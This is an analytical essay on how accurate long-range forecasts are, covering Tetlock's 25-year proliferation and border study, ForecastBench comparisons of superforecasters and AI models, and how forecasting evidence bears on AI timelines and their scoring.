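Forecasts of ten years or more are even harder to score than those on Metaculus and PredictionBook. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), the review that prompted niplav's study, gives several reasons. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true on time depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000, but the two sources that researchers found disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

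Old forecasts also rarely include probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. We usually have no simple baseline to compare them with, such as an extension of the existing trend, so we can't tell how hard they were to get right. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the best-known exercises never checked the results.

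### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) avoided most of these problems by asking experts for probabilities on precise questions about world politics. The book didn't test whether forecasts are no better than chance beyond about five years, though people sometimes cite it as showing this. Accuracy fell with range, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected from hearing that claim. Very few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock wrote the book, and none of the 25-year ones had.

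In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the longer forecasts after they came due. In 1988, 13 people, including four experts on nuclear proliferation, judged how likely each of 21 countries and groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people, including 11 experts on proliferation and nine on borders, did the same for a slightly different list of 21, and also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

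| Subject | Range | Base rate | Brier score, all forecasters | Brier score, experts | Score for always giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 years | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 10 years | 10% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 25 years | 12% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
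| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Scores on both subjects were worse at longer ranges, partly because more events happen in 25 years than in 5, which moves the base rates closer to one half. On borders, the forecasters' score worsened by 0.09 between 5 and 25 years, and the score for always forecasting the base rate worsened by 0.08.

Comparing forecasters' scores with the base-rate score is therefore more informative. On borders, the forecasters' score was about a third lower (better) than the base-rate score at five years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. The proliferation experts' score at 25 years was still half the base-rate score. This comparison is demanding because it uses base rates known only in hindsight.

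Experts forecast nuclear proliferation better than generalists did, but not border changes. For countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% and generalists 52%. For countries that didn't, the averages were 9% and 13%. Experts gave slightly lower probabilities than generalists to the border changes that happened (37% against 41%). Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are better understood than the causes of border changes.

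Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. They also spent only about a minute on each country. Above all, the researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period was fairly calm. The study therefore shows that some 25-year forecasts can beat a simple rule, but not that most can.

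Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores, which suggested that at just over 50 years, border forecasts would become no better than always answering 50%. Like niplav's failed horizon estimates, this curve extends well beyond the data and relies on a benchmark that is too easy to beat. Someone who gave every border change a probability of zero would have scored 0.23 at 25 years, which is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

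### Asking the same question at several ranges

Tetlock and colleagues asked about every country at each of several fixed ranges, which avoids much of the selection effect in niplav's data. Researchers using this design still have to wait for each deadline before scoring its forecasts, and they have to compare each range with its own base rate.

Unlike in niplav's comparison within questions, people make all their forecasts at one time, and the deadline varies.

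*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test of forecasting by people and AI models. Some questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, come from public datasets. Forecasters answer each of these for eight dates at fixed ranges, from a week to ten years ahead. They answer questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites only once.

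The paper gives results for the four shortest ranges. The human forecasters were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The AI model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also received the crowd's forecasts on the market questions.

| Range | Forecasts | Brier score, superforecasters | Brier score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 106 | 0.076 | 0.093 |
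| 30 days | 112 | 0.121 | 0.163 |
| 90 days | 110 | 0.172 | 0.151 |
| 180 days | 169 | 0.082 | 0.110 |

The superforecasters' scores got worse up to 90 days, then improved sharply at 180 days. The 180-day row has about 60 more forecasts than the others, probably from the market questions. Those questions were easier, but they don't explain the improvement. If the extra forecasts scored 0.074, the superforecasters' average on market questions, the rest of the row would still average about 0.087.

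A likelier explanation is that everyone forecast at about the same time, so each range corresponds to a single date. More than a third of the forecasts were about economics and business. If share prices fell sharply just before the 90-day date, for example, many forecasts would be wrong together. Separating the effects of range and date would require many rounds of forecasts.

AI models have improved a lot since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This result combines all the forecast ranges that have resolved. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for differences in question difficulty.

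It also provides little evidence about forecasts several years ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that most of the resolved questions have short ranges. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the dates support this point. According to *The copier line*, the superforecasters now have 521 resolved dataset questions, up from 422 in the original paper, which suggests that the one-year forecasts have since come due. The three-year forecasts won't come due until 2027, and the ten-year ones not until 2034. Paleka and colleagues also warn that accuracy at short range may not carry over to longer ranges.

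### AI forecasts from 2022

Some forecasts of AI progress itself have now resolved. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity and related trends. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

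| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so the errors aren't independent. The Olympiad result may also be affected by the bias from early resolution. The question seems to have asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI had already won. The other three questions asked how high scores would be, so they would have resolved even if progress had been slow.

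Dillon found the opposite error on PredictionBook and Metaculus, where forecasters expected more events than occurred, especially at long range. Lowering every long-range probability to correct for this would have made the 2022 AI forecasts worse.

The direction of the error seems to depend on the subject. The people who underestimated AI overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In the 25-year study, people overestimated nuclear proliferation by an average of 6 percentage points and underestimated border changes by 3. We therefore can't assume that forecasts about AI will err in the same direction as forecasts about other subjects.

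Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts had similar accuracy. As individuals, neither group did better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to people's views on the risks humanity faces by 2100, so we can't use it to judge whose long-range views to trust.

### What this means for AI timelines

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, give a recent AI timeline in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). On 10 November 2026, they all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform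 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their previous forecasts were less than three months old. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the earliest date, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

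An AI timeline is a forecast about one event, so the relevant result from niplav's study is that forecasts on the same question usually improve as resolution approaches. *WorldReasoner* (2026) found the same pattern in AI agents, which answered about 62–65% of questions correctly early in the forecasting period and 77–80% a day before resolution. If timelines behave similarly, forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive should improve as its arrival approaches.

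The good scores of long-range questions on PredictionBook give us no reason to trust AI timelines, because those scores depend on which questions people asked and how they resolved. A forecast that Sweden won't build nuclear weapons within 25 years can score very well, but that doesn't make it any easier to predict when AI will surpass human researchers.

We also can't use a timeline forecast's range to look up how accurate it is likely to be, because nobody knows the range until the event happens. The November forecasts had a range of about a year if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in late 2027, and about fourteen years if it arrives in 2040. People who expect the event soon may feel confident because they think they are forecasting at short range, but the range is short only if their forecast is right.

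#### Scoring a distribution over dates

niplav scored single probabilities on yes-or-no questions, while a timeline spreads probability over many possible dates. One date can't summarise it. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, that was their most likely year, but their medians were later. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened.

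We can turn a timeline into binary questions by choosing several deadlines. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that an event will happen by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2030 and 85% by the end of 2040. If it happens in 2029, the Brier scores are

- 2027: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09
- 2030: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- 2040: (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225

Each question has a known range, so we could compare ranges fairly if we had timelines for many different events. With one event, all three scores depend on the same outcome.

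Probabilities for different deadlines also need to be consistent. If an event has the same chance p of happening in each period, its chance of happening within n periods is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 20% chance every five years becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who gave at least 10% for the first five years usually raised their probabilities for longer periods by less than the formula implies. The formula doesn't fit AI if the yearly chance is rising, but it is a useful check on whether someone has thought about the later dates.

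#### Wide distributions and slow trends

One response to weak long-range accuracy is to give a wide distribution and update it often. The AI Futures Project updates often. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, before the large change in November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly and felt "somewhat more confident" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

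All three updates moved the dates earlier. Forecasters who can predict which way their next update will go should make the change now, so a long run of updates in one direction would suggest that they were reacting too slowly. Three updates are too few to tell, because if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

The distribution should probably be wider than the range of dates from different methods. In November, the group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but they shared some evidence and assumptions, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. A wide distribution allows for the event coming sooner than expected as well as later, so weak accuracy is not in itself a reason to move the median later.

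Forecasters should be especially careful about giving very low probabilities to important events. The Brier score does little to discourage such forecasts, so Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes. If an event happens, the logarithmic score is −ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave it. For the Olympiad result, forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% would get Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. Their logarithmic scores would differ much more, at 3.8 and 2.5.

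The other response is that some slow trends stay predictable for years. The 25-year study and the success of simple rules on the 2022 questions give some support for this. AI has fairly steady trends too. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of this length at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

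The trend continued, but changes in its speed greatly affect the dates it predicts. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, take 5.7 years at 210 days each and 3.7 years at 135 days each. Someone who correctly expected exponential growth to continue could still be wrong about the date by two years. Lifland and colleagues add that nobody knows what task length would show that AI can replace software engineers, or whether any length would.

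One recent forecast based on extending a trend did fairly well. In March 2026, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, extended the trend on ForecastBench and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in May 2027, with an interval from April 2026 to May 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026, ten months before the central date but inside the interval. This is only one forecast, and its target was a score on an existing test, which is much easier to define and measure than the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

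#### Why the study gives no numerical discount

We can't use niplav's study to derive a rule for adjusting timelines, such as adding a year for every five years of range. Its slopes within questions can't be extended over years, and its estimated horizons are unreliable. Even a reliable slope would measure how much Brier scores worsen, not which way the forecasts are wrong. For example, if an event has a true probability of 50%, forecasts of 30% and 70% have the same expected Brier score, 0.29, even though they need correcting in opposite directions.
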